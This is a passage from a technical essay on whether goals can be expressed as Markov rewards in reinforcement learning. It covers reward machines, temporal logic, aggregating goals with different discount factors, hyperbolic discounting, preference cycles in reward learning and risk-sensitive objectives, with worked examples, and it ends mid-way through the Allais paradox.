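Suppose a robot is told never to enter a room it can't leave, and it enters a storeroom and stays there. In one building the storeroom door locks behind the robot, and in another the door opens from both sides. The robot's trajectory is the same in both buildings, but it has broken the instruction only in the first.

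Skalse and Abate represent such goals with a reward that depends on the transition probabilities as well as the state and action. They prove that in any single environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as this reward does. In the first building, for example, the designer can penalise entering the storeroom. But no single ordinary reward matches that ranking in every environment, unless the modal goal doesn't actually depend on the transition probabilities.

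They consider a separate reward for each environment unsatisfactory, because the designer would have to list all the states from which the agent can get back, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unknown environments. This is a serious problem when a robot is exploring an unmapped place, but less of one when the designer has a map and can compute the list.

Modal goals are also a problem for the approach of Bowling and colleagues, who rank histories so that someone can state a goal before knowing the environment. In the storeroom example, the same history is acceptable in one building but not in the other.

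Modal goals may be more robust. If a robot is trained to avoid unsafe states in a simulation that underestimates how often it slips, it may learn to walk right next to them. A robot trained to avoid any state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one keeps its distance. Skalse and Abate point out that some methods for avoiding side effects already use such goals, and they sketch a more general learning method.

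### Goals about how often the agent visits each state

Other goals concern how often the agent visits each state on average. Expected return is a sum of the expected discounted visits to each transition, weighted by the rewards, so it may not be able to express a goal that depends nonlinearly on these visits.

Suppose a robot keeps returning to a fork, where it goes to the left room with probability p and to the right room otherwise. We want it to visit both rooms equally often. If the left room gives a reward of 5 and the right room gives 3, the policy's value is proportional to 5p + 3(1 − p), so always going left is best. If the rewards are equal, every p is equally good. No choice of rewards makes p = ½ better than every other p.

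A common measure of evenness is the entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is 0 if the robot always goes to the same room, 0.33 if p = 0.9, and 0.69 if p = ½. The robot can maximise the entropy by using rewards that change with its behaviour, such as −ln of each room's share of the visits. At p = 0.9, these rewards are 0.1 for the left room and 2.3 for the right, so the robot starts going right more often. At p = ½, both are 0.69. If we then fixed the rewards at 0.69, the robot would have no reason to keep its visits even.

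Even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot represent this goal. Suppose the robot tosses a coin once to choose a room, then goes to that room forever. Its expected visits to the two rooms are equal, so the goal ranks this policy at the top. But the policy is a lottery between "always left" and "always right", both of which the goal ranks at the bottom. This ranking violates independence. Any utility function on histories would give the lottery the average of the two policies' values, so it could not rank the lottery above both.

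The example also suggests that expected visits may be the wrong thing to care about. Someone who wants a robot to clean both rooms would not be satisfied with a coin toss that leaves one of them dirty forever. If they want visits to be even within each run, they have a preference over histories, and remembering the past can help.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify an objective, including functions of expected visits. It gives another goal that no utility function on trajectories can express: making an event happen with at least 50% probability, without caring about any further increase. A utility function that favours the event also favours making it more likely, even above 50%.

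They prove that any function of expected visits can be written as a combination of separate reward functions, one for each possible transition. With 20 states and 4 actions, this takes 20 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 reward functions, which they acknowledge may be infeasible to specify and optimise.

### Adding memory to the state

The shops and the grid are different, because a little memory solves both problems. If the state includes the last fruit the robot stocked, the owner can give a reward of 1 whenever the next fruit is different. This increases the number of states from two to five: the first shop before the robot has stocked anything, and each shop paired with each possible last fruit. For the robot that circles the grid, the state needs to include the direction of its last move, which multiplies the number of states by at most five.

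Abel and colleagues leave this repair aside because they take the environment, including its states, as given. A follow-up paper, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), covers rewards that depend on more than the latest transition.

A *reward machine* adds only the memory that a task requires. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced it in 2018. The machine has a finite number of modes. It switches between them when certain events happen, and its mode determines which reward the agent gets.

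For example, suppose a robot must fetch a parcel from A, then go to B, and never enter C. Four modes are enough:

| Mode | Robot reaches A | Robot reaches B | Robot enters C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs A | Switch to "needs B" | No change | Switch to "failed" |
| Needs B | No change | Reward 1, switch to "done" | Switch to "failed" |
| Done | No change | No change | Reward −1, switch to "failed" |
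| Failed | No change | No change | No change |

Reaching B earns a reward in only one of the modes, so no Markov reward based on the robot's position alone can reproduce this. But the reward is Markov if the state includes both the position and the mode. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) describes the result as an MDP over all pairs of an environment state and a machine state. A grid with 100 squares has 400 such pairs, so the machine adds 300 states. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) notes that with discounted rewards, an optimal policy can depend only on the current pair, so it needs only finite memory in the original environment.

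Standard algorithms work on these pairs. *Reward Machines* (2020) gives a version of Q-learning that updates the machine's mode after every step and learns a separate value for each action in each pair. The extra states need not require proportionally more experience, because the machine's rules are known. After the robot moves from one square to another, we can work out the reward it would have received in each of the four modes and update the values for all four.

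The number of modes can still grow quickly:

| Goal | What the agent must remember | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch A, then B, never C | The current stage | 4 |
| Visit 20 places in a fixed order | The next place | 21 |
| Visit 20 places in any order | Which places it has visited | 1,048,576 |
| Bring coffee to any of three people within 30 steps of a request | The time since each person's last request | 29,791 |
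| Keep visits to two rooms as equal as possible, whatever happened before | The difference between the two counts | No limit |

The coffee goal is adapted from *Rewarding Behaviors*, a 1996 paper by Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove. They wanted to reward a robot for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it. Tracking one person's requests takes 31 modes, to cover the possible waiting times and the case of no recent request. Tracking three people's requests takes 31³.

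No reward machine can express the last goal in the table. According to *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reward machines have the expressive power of a regular language. They can handle sequences, loops and conditions, but they cannot count without limit. A library robot that must return exactly as many books as it takes out would need to count this way. If it can never have more than 50 books out at once, however, 51 modes are enough. Because of physical limits like this, many goals need only a finite number of modes in practice, though that number may be large.

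### Temporal logic and reward programs

Writing out a machine by hand is tedious. *Linear temporal logic* is a more compact notation that adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The parcel task becomes "eventually A and, after that, eventually B; and always not C". A trajectory either satisfies the formula or doesn't, and a policy ranks higher if it has a higher probability of satisfying it.

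For the parcel task, this ranking matches the reward machine's if there is no discounting. The rewards then add up to 1 if the robot satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is the probability of success. With γ = 0.99, the two rankings differ. Suppose one robot reaches B after 10 steps and enters C 100 steps later, while another reaches B after 100 steps and never enters C. The discounted totals are 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57 for the robot that broke the rule and 0.37 for the one that kept it. A penalty of 10 for entering C would correct this case, but not one where the robot waits 400 steps before entering C.

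Subramani and colleagues prove that this is a general limitation. Under discounted rewards, with or without a reward machine, a tiny change in a policy causes only a tiny change in its value. But a robot with a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering C at every step will almost certainly enter it eventually, so its probability of never entering C is 0. That probability jumps to 1 only when the chance per step is exactly 0. The conflict comes from discounting, so adding memory does not remove it.

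Temporal logic has the opposite weakness. A formula is either true or false, so it cannot rank reaching B in 10 steps above reaching it in 100 and also rank both above never reaching it. Subramani and colleagues find that temporal logic, reward machines and average reward can each express something the other two cannot. They conclude that no option they studied can express everything the others can and is also easy to optimise with current techniques. However, their comparison covers only stationary policies, and they did not examine in detail how hard each kind of objective is to optimise.

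A more flexible option is to represent a goal as a program that produces rewards, as Guy Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2025. Abel and Ho list such programs as more expressive than Markov rewards, able to refer to time and to build complex goals from simpler ones. A program can count the library robot's books with a single variable. But to plan one step at a time, the agent must include that variable in its state, so a short program can still create an infinite planning problem.

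All of these methods require the agent to recognise the relevant events. If the parcel robot mistakes another room for A, its machine switches to the wrong mode, and every later reward may be wrong. The methods also require someone to decide what is worth remembering. Methods that learn rewards from human judgements usually assume a Markov reward. If the person giving the judgements cares about something the state leaves out, these methods will still produce a reward function, but the wrong one. Subramani and colleagues describe the work on learning reward machines and temporal formulas as preliminary.

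## Can goals with different time preferences share one reward?

Each goal in the previous section was a problem for Markov rewards by itself. Problems can also arise when one agent has to serve several goals, even if a Markov reward works for each goal separately. For example, a household robot may work for a couple who differ in how much they care about next year. In 2023, Pitis proved that under some mild conditions, no Markov reward can combine goals whose discounts differ.

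### The procrastinator

Pitis's example is an agent that chooses between work and play every day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares mostly about today's fun. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9, because the benefits of work come later anyway. The agent values a plan by adding up its value for play and its value for work:

| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Total |
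|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Seen from today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and working tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. But when tomorrow comes, playing that day is again worth 0.5 and working 0.3. An agent that replans every morning will therefore play every day, always intending to start work the next day. Playing forever is the worst of the four plans.

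A Markov reward cannot fix this. The example has only one state, so with a fixed discount, any Markov reward makes it best to play every day, makes it best to work every day, or makes all plans equally good.

### Harsanyi's theorem

One might blame the agent's habit of adding the two values. But a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, which Mongin (1994) counts among the most fascinating results of early social choice theory, leaves little alternative. Suppose that each member of a group has preferences that satisfy the vNM axioms, and that the group's combined preference satisfies them too. Suppose also that the combined preference satisfies *Pareto indifference*: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Then the combined utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

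V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

The "members" can be people, or one person's competing goals.

By Pareto indifference, two lotteries that give every member the same expected utility are equally good for the group, so the combined utility can depend only on the members' utilities. A coin flip between two lotteries gives each member the average of their expected utilities from the two, and by the vNM axioms the same must hold for the combined utility. The combined utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, because only functions of that form always preserve averages.

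The theorem does not determine the weights, but they must be the same for every state and policy. Some may be negative, which Pitis accepts so that the group can go against a sociopath's preferences when everyone else is indifferent. The theorem also fails if the members disagree about how likely things are.

### Why the discounts must be equal

Now suppose that the members' preferences and the combined preference also satisfy dynamic consistency. By the generalised Bellman relation, each of them then has its own discount for every state and action. Consider two plans for tomorrow, and let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between their utilities tomorrow for two members. We can calculate the difference in combined utility today in two ways:

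- Discount each member's difference, then add: w₁Γ₁d₁ + w₂Γ₂d₂
- Add the differences, then apply the combined discount: Γ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)

The results must agree for every pair of plans. If the second member is indifferent between two plans, d₂ = 0, so Γ = Γ₁. Similarly, Γ = Γ₂ if the first member is indifferent. Every member with nonzero weight must therefore have the same discount as the group.

The procrastinator's goals show the conflict. Here are three plans that start tomorrow, with their values tomorrow:

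| Plan | Value for play | Value for work |
|---|---|---|
| A: play one day, then work forever | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| B: work one day, then play forever | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C: work forever with probability 0.1, otherwise play forever | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A beats B by 2.4, all from work, so that lead is worth 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 today. C beats B by 0.4, all from play, so that lead is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 today. No single discount factor gives both values, because the factor is 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play.

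This makes the agent's preference reverse from one day to the next. Let D be a gamble that gives A with probability 1/8 and B otherwise. Today, D leads B by 0.27 and C leads B by 0.2, so the agent prefers D to C. Tomorrow, D's lead is 0.3 and C's is 0.4, so it prefers C.

Economists had found similar conflicts. According to Stéphane Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), a group preference that respects its members' preferences can be stationary only if they all have the same constant discount rate. In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), Jackson and Yariv prove that if members of a group share one stream of consumption but have different discount factors, any time-consistent rule that respects unanimous preferences follows a single member, the dictator.

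In one example, Constantine and Patience are a couple with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They choose between 10 units of utility each today and 15 each tomorrow by adding their discounted utilities. The totals are 10 + 10 = 20 and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are a day later, the totals are 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35, so they wait for the 15.

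### Letting the weights change

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's result depends on a hidden assumption that an agent is time-consistent only if its preferences are stationary and *time-invariant* (it ranks future streams the same way every day). A group whose members discount the future differently cannot have stationary preferences, but it can still keep to its plans if its ranking changes with the date.

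The same distinction affects how to read Jackson and Yariv's experiment, in which people chose streams of payoffs for groups with different discount factors. Fewer than 2% of them were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But Millner and Heal point out that the subjects made one-off choices. Because the subjects could not reconsider a plan after its first step, the experiment shows that their preferences were not stationary, but it doesn't show that they would have abandoned their plans.

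Millner and Heal derive the way the weights must change, and Pitis later reaches the same rule for agents in an MDP. If weights can differ from one day to the next, the two calculations above agree as long as

weight tomorrow = weight today × Γᵢ/Γ

for every member i. Each goal's weight shrinks with its own discount. For the procrastinator, play's weight relative to work is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 at every step:

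| Day | Relative weight of play | Weighted value of playing | Value of working | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Play |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.30 | Work |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Work |

Playing is better only while its relative weight is above 0.6, so the agent plays once and works from then on, which is the plan it preferred on the first day.

All of the axioms still hold for preferences after any given history, but the Markov preference assumption no longer does, because the combined preference depends on the past even though neither goal does. Pitis restores the assumption by storing one number per goal in the state, which is far less than the whole history. In this example, the stored number only tracks elapsed time, because play's weight falls whether the agent works or plays. An agent that worked on day 1 by mistake would therefore not get its day of play on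 day 2.

The rule determines only the ratios between the weights, not the combined discount Γ. One could set Γ to the largest individual discount or choose it so that the weights add up to 1. Pitis considers this choice a normative question and does not answer it. The choice of Γ does not affect the agent's decisions after a given history, but it does affect comparisons between situations with different histories.

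### Binding later generations

By day 11, play has less than 0.3% of its original relative weight. Whether this is fair depends on who the members are. Millner and Heal imagine twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner with changing weights gives each of them half and never redistributes the money. A planner with fixed weights returns ten years later, finds Ada has spent most of her share, and takes some of Bertha's savings to make them equal again. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha. Changing weights avoid it because they are equivalent to fixed weights on each sister's utility counted from the day of the inheritance.

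Their other example is a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. Some citizens want to use it quickly, and others want to save it for their descendants. Each generation has to decide how much to extract. With changing weights, impatient citizens born a century later would have almost no say, even though, unlike Ada, they have not spent anything. Millner and Heal expect each generation to apply its own weights instead, but they are predicting political behaviour, not defending it.

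Pitis argues that dynamic consistency makes the first generation a dictator, and that people should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences forever. Even if every generation's utility gets a positive weight, the result is still what Chichilnisky called a dictatorship of the present when there are infinitely many generations and utilities are bounded. Ignoring time altogether also fails, because the procrastinator's best stationary policy is to work forever, even though a single day of play at the start would make the first decision maker better off and harm nobody later.

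One compromise is to let each generation commit the agent for N steps and then reset the weights. Playing once and working for 30 days is worth about 3.09 to the first decision maker, which is more than working forever, but the agent plays again after every reset.

Pitis prefers *historical discounting*, which gradually forgets old weights. If we set Γ to 0.9, so that work's weight stays at 1, the rule for play becomes

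new weight = η × (5/9) × old weight + (1 − η)

Setting η = 1 gives the consistent rule, while with η = 0 the agent starts afresh every day and procrastinates forever. With η = 0.95, it plays once and then works, as before, but play's weight levels off at about 0.11 instead of falling to zero. With η = 0.8, it plays for two days before working, and with η = 0.5 it never works.

The benefit appears when preferences change. In Pitis's simulation, the agent's preferences change gradually over its first ten steps, as it comes to value an occasional day of play (at most one every ten days).

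| η | Best behaviour | Value to the first decision maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work 50 days, then play every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, later decision makers eventually get what they want, and the first decision maker loses almost nothing because it hardly cares about anything after day 50. It would lose much more if its discount factor were 0.999. The agent also deliberately departs from its original plan, and someone still has to choose η.

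### Hyperbolic discounting

If the weights stay fixed, the group's inconsistency follows a familiar pattern in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows. Constantine and Patience together value a unit of utility tomorrow at (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65, and a unit the day after at (0.25 + 0.64)/2 = 0.445. The first day of delay reduces the value by 35%, and the second reduces what remains by 32%. For long delays, Constantine's share is negligible and the couple discounts at nearly Patience's rate of 20% a day.

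If a group's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average after a delay of t is

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

so the values are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This is *hyperbolic* discounting, whose general form is 1/(1 + kt). Many experiments have found something close to it in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons. It explains why an extra day's wait for a second apple can seem too long today but worthwhile in a month, which violates stationarity.

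The same average can come from a single agent that is unsure about a risk. If the agent faces a constant hazard rate λ, its chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which is ordinary discounting with γ = e^(−λ). In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that if λ is unknown, with an exponential distribution of mean k, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). For example, someone who doubts that a stranger will keep a promise tomorrow may reasonably expect a promise that has held for a month to hold for another day.

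However, an agent that is uncertain about risk can still be consistent. Each day it survives is evidence that the hazard is low. By Bayes' rule, the agent should multiply the probability of each possible λ by e^(−λ), which is the discount factor for that λ, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Pitis applies the same rule to the weights of goals, as do Millner and Heal. An agent that updates this way keeps to its plans, but it would reverse them if it returned to its original beliefs every morning.

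*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) uses the integral to build an agent that discounts hyperbolically. A neural network learns action values for several discount factors at once, using ordinary Q-learning for each, and the agent acts on a weighted sum of these values. Because the weights are fixed, the agent can still reverse its plans in a task with several decisions.

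They first tested the method on a task with a single decision. The agent chooses a path, where path i takes i² steps and ends with a reward of i, and faces an unknown hazard with a mean of 0.05 per step. The hyperbolic agent estimated the values of the paths almost perfectly. An agent with γ = 0.975 picked the right path but misjudged the others. By the formulas, a path with a reward of 10 after 100 steps is worth 1.67, but this agent would value it at 0.80 and wrongly prefer a reward of 1 after one step.

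The hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 Atari games. But an agent that learned values for several discount factors and acted on the values for just one did about as well. The improvement therefore came from learning the additional values, not from making hyperbolic choices. Atari games have little of the uncertain risk that would make such choices useful.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes an agent that learns from experience how to weight different discount factors in each state. The agent adapted to three small grid tasks in a row, although in the third it favoured poor discount factors in five of the runs. It chooses weights to reduce errors in its estimate of undiscounted reward, so the method does not determine how much each goal should count.

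### When people vote on comparisons

Applying Harsanyi's theorem means adding up utilities, which requires knowing how strong each member's preferences are. Researchers who train language models usually know only which of two answers different people prefer. Pooling these comparisons amounts to voting, and a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when each voter is consistent.

Differences in discounting are enough to cause this. Suppose three people with discount factors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 compare three streams, each of which pays out over three periods:

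| Stream | Value at γ = 0.2 | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (70, 0, 100) | 74 | 95 | 134 |
| B = (52, 100, 0) | 72 | 102 | 132 |
| C = (0, 200, 0) | 40 | 100 | 160 |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority preference forms a cycle. Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles are hard to avoid under any non-dictatorial voting rule that respects unanimity, unless the set of available streams is severely restricted. Adding the values avoids the cycle and ranks B first, with totals of 303 for A, 306 for B and 300 for C.

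Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show what a cycle does to a learned reward. The standard model assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−difference))

In one example, the first of three answers beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. A probability of 2/3 requires a reward difference of ln 2, so the three differences should add up to 3 ln 2. But for any three rewards, r₁ − r₂, r₂ − r₃ and r₃ − r₁ add up to zero, so no scalar reward can produce these probabilities. The closest fit gives all three answers the same reward, which implies a probability of 1/2 for every pair and leaves the agent no basis for choosing among them.

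More detailed descriptions of the answers do not solve this. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's error has two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and it shrinks as the descriptions get more detailed. The other comes from cycles in the preferences, and it tends to grow with detail, because a coarse description can hide a cycle by merging some of the answers. In tests on people's joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Adding the right information to the state helps with goals that depend on the past, but here the missing information is who made each comparison.

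### Would a common discount solve the problem?

Pitis raises the possibility that a designer could apply the same time preference to everyone, if there were a correct one. The discounts would then be equal, and a Markov reward could combine the goals. Similarly, Harsanyi's theorem already requires everyone to use the same probabilities, so a designer may have to replace people's actual beliefs with better-informed ones.

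This is most plausible when people discount because of a risk that they share and could agree about. But some risks differ between people. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate, based on Canadian data, that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than he will, so even perfectly informed spouses would have reason to discount their savings differently. When people discount simply because they care less about the future, it is unclear what fact would show that one of them is mistaken.

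A common discount can also change which plan is best. If the procrastinator applies any single discount to both work and play, the best plan is to play forever, because play earns 0.5 each day and work earns 0.3. The designer could raise the reward for work above 0.5, but then the procrastinator would never play. One day of play followed by work was the best plan only because the two goals had different discounts.

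A common discount would remove the cycle between the three streams, because all three people would then rank them the same way. But people who compare jokes or answers from a language model also differ in taste, so their votes can still form a cycle even if they agree completely about time.

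## Should the agent care about more than the average return?

An agent that maximises expected return prefers an even chance of 0 or 2.2 to a sure return of 1. Someone deciding how a surgical robot or a pension fund should behave would often choose the sure 1. Expected utility, and even a Markov reward, can represent some kinds of caution like this. Other kinds violate the independence axiom, so no utility function can represent them.

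### Risk aversion that a reward can express

Suppose each step brings a payoff, such as an amount of money, and a history with total payoff X has utility 1 − e^(−βX), where the positive number β measures how much the agent dislikes risk. With β = ln 2, the utility is 1 − 2^(−X), so totals of 0, 1 and 3 have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.875. The agent then prefers a sure 1 to an even chance of 0 or 3, which has an expected utility of 0.4375. It also prefers a sure 1 to a coin flip between nothing and any prize, however large, because every prize has a utility below 1 and so the flip has an expected utility below 0.5.

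Putting a step with payoff r in front of a history with total X gives

1 − e^(−β(r+X)) = (1 − e^(−βr)) + e^(−βr) × (1 − e^(−βX))

This is the form that memorylessness requires, with a reward of 1 − e^(−βr) and a multiplier of e^(−βr). If e^(−β) = 0.5, a payoff of 1 followed by a payoff of 2 has utility 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, the same as a single payoff of 3. So an agent can be risk-averse about its payoffs while maximising an ordinary expected sum of transformed rewards with a variable discount. The multiplier exceeds 1 when the payoff is negative, which memorylessness allows but temporal γ-indifference does not.

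With exponential utility, past payoffs scale all later differences in utility by the same factor, so they cannot change which continuation is best. They can change it if utility is the square root of the total payoff. An agent with nothing then prefers a sure 1 to an even chance of 0 or 3 (expected utility 1 against 0.87), but an agent that already has 10 prefers the gamble (3.38 against 3.32). *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) proves that for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discount, dynamic programming without extra memory can exactly optimise only the mean and exponential utility. This holds even if the algorithm stores the whole distribution of returns for each state instead of one number.

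Ronald Howard and James Matheson built planning methods for exponential utility in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). They worked with the *certain equivalent*, the sure payoff that the agent considers exactly as good as a lottery:

certain equivalent = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βX)]

An even chance of 0 or 3 has a certain equivalent of 0.83, although its mean is 1.5. Howard and Matheson used value iteration for processes of finite length. For endless processes, they used policy iteration to find the stationary policy whose certain equivalent grows fastest per step.

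### Why a constant discount breaks the pattern

Now suppose the agent discounts its payoffs by γ before applying the exponential. If X is the discounted total from the second step on, then

e^(−β(r+γX)) = e^(−βr) × e^(−βγX)

The agent's aversion to risk in X is now βγ instead of β, and for payoffs n steps away it is βγⁿ. The agent is therefore almost neutral about risks in the distant future.

With β = ln 2 and γ = 0.9, the agent prefers a sure 1 to an even chance of 0 or 3 when both are up to three steps away, but prefers the gamble when they are four or more steps away. Adding the same steps before two options can thus reverse the agent's preference between them, which violates memorylessness. Like any agent without stationary preferences, it must either abandon its plans or let its ranking change with the date.

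*Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) gives an example with an endless series of lotteries, each with a prize of 7. Before each lottery, the agent can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and accept a 20% chance. With β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy takes the money in the first four lotteries and pays for the better odds in all later ones. Its certain equivalent is about 22.8, compared with 21.4 for always paying, which is the best of the three fixed choices.

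The result that optimal policies may have to change over time goes back to Stratton Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976). However, Bäuerle and colleagues prove that in finite problems, some optimal policy eventually stops changing, and if β is small enough, it never has to change. *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms for finding nearly optimal policies that change only during an initial period, whose length grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

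A designer who wants both discounting and a memoryless preference can treat the discount as a real chance that the process ends. If the process continues with probability γ after every step, exponential utility of the undiscounted total gives the same reward as before and a multiplier of γe^(−βr). A discount and a chance of ending are interchangeable for a risk-neutral agent but not for a risk-averse one.

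The economics paper *Once Upon a Time Preference* reaches a related conclusion from the other direction. It separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to time, as Epstein-Zin utility does, and finds that allowing a general attitude to risk rules out pure time preference unless one gives up some of the rationality conditions.

In 2013, Matthew Sobel connected discounting to risk neutrality more directly. He assumed that a preference over random streams of payoffs is complete and transitive, continuous, and not indifferent among all streams. His result depends mostly on a fourth, less familiar axiom, which he called decomposition. Together, the four axioms imply that the discount factors are unique and that the agent can compare streams by their random present values alone. If the agent also has a vNM utility function, that function must be linear, so the agent is risk neutral.

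An agent can discount without being risk neutral. For example, an agent with exponential utility for its discounted total compares streams by their present values but is risk averse, so it must violate one of Sobel's axioms. In a follow-up, Sobel (2024) identifies the converse of decomposition as the condition that makes utility linear. Without the converse, the axioms allow discounting with other attitudes to risk. The theorem concerns risk in the quantities that the agent discounts. If these are already utilities, as rewards in an MDP usually are, then maximizing expected utility means being risk neutral about them.

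### A penalty for variance

Engineers often express caution more directly, by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean return. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 per unit of variance. A guaranteed return of 1 has no variance, so it scores 1. An even chance of 0 or 2.2 has a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 1.21, so it scores 1.1 − 0.2 × 1.21 = 0.858. The agent therefore prefers the guaranteed return, even though its mean is lower.

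Now mix each option evenly with a sure 10:

| Lottery | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 10, each with probability ½ | 5.5 | 20.25 | 1.450 |
| 0 or 2.2, each with probability ¼, and 10 with probability ½ | 5.55 | 20.41 | 1.469 |

The order has reversed, so the preference violates independence. Once a return of 10 is possible, most of the variance comes from the gap between 10 and the other returns, and the gamble narrows that gap slightly because its average is higher.

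A variance penalty has a second defect, unrelated to mixing, which is that it penalizes returns above the mean as well as below it. A free ticket with a 10% chance of winning 10 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9. With a penalty of 0.2 times the variance, the ticket scores −0.8, so the agent turns it down.

For small β, the certain equivalent under exponential utility is approximately the mean minus β/2 times the variance. With β = 0.4, the gamble between 0 and 2.2 has a certain equivalent of 0.865, close to the 0.858 above. But an agent with exponential utility accepts the free ticket, and no mixture can reverse its preferences. A designer who only wants moderate caution therefore has little reason to penalize the variance directly.

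### Which axiom fails?

Bowling and colleagues use a variance penalty to discuss risk as a challenge to the reward hypothesis. An agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, which it cannot influence. It then chooses between an action that yields 0 and one that yields 1. If both first rewards are equally likely and the penalty is 2.5, the four deterministic policies score as follows:

| Second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
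|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| The same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |

For any penalty above 2, the best policy is to take the opposite of the first reward, which an agent can do only if it remembers that reward. Any Markov reward has an optimal policy that ignores the past, so Bowling and colleagues correctly infer that the goal violates one of their conditions, which they identify as temporal γ-indifference. They suggest adding the first reward to the state.

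But independence fails too. A sure total of 2 is better than a sure total of 1, yet mixing each evenly with a sure total of 1 reverses the preference. The first becomes an even chance of 1 or 2 and scores 0.875, while the second is still a sure 1 and scores 1.

Temporal γ-indifference holds here if we test it only on individual histories. If we put a reward of 1 in front of two histories with totals a and b, the condition requires a discount γ that satisfies 1 − γ² = 4 × 2.5 × γ, which gives γ ≈ 0.1 whatever a and b are. The condition fails only when the reward is followed by lotteries with different variances. Independence would extend the condition from individual histories to lotteries, so it is the missing axiom in this example.

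The distinction affects which fixes work. If the state includes the first reward, a designer can make the right policy optimal by rewarding the opposite choice. But no reward, even one that depends on the entire history, reproduces the whole ranking of policies, because a variance penalty does not correspond to any utility function on histories. The diagnosis would be right if the goal were instead to minimise the expected squared distance between the total and 1. That goal has the same best policy but satisfies independence, and a reward can represent it fully if the state includes the running total.

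### Must a rational agent satisfy independence?

The main argument for independence comes from dynamic consistency. Suppose the cautious agent with a penalty of 0.2 will get 10 if a coin lands tails, and either a sure 1 or the gamble between 0 and 2.2 if it lands heads. Before the toss, the agent prefers the gamble on heads and would give up as much as 0.0185 of its return to replace the sure 1. If the coin lands heads, only the choice between the two remains, and the agent would give up as much as 0.142 to switch back. It can then end up with the sure 1 it had at first, minus the return it gave up for both switches.

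This argument needs three assumptions. The agent must keep to its plans, it must evaluate what lies ahead as if the past had not happened, and it must treat a two-stage lottery like the equivalent one-stage lottery. Someone who rejects independence can reject any of the three. Kreps and Porteus dropped the last one by letting the agent care about when it learns the outcome.

The economist Maurice Allais constructed the best-known counterexample in 1953. It consists of two choices:

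- $1 million for certain, or a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
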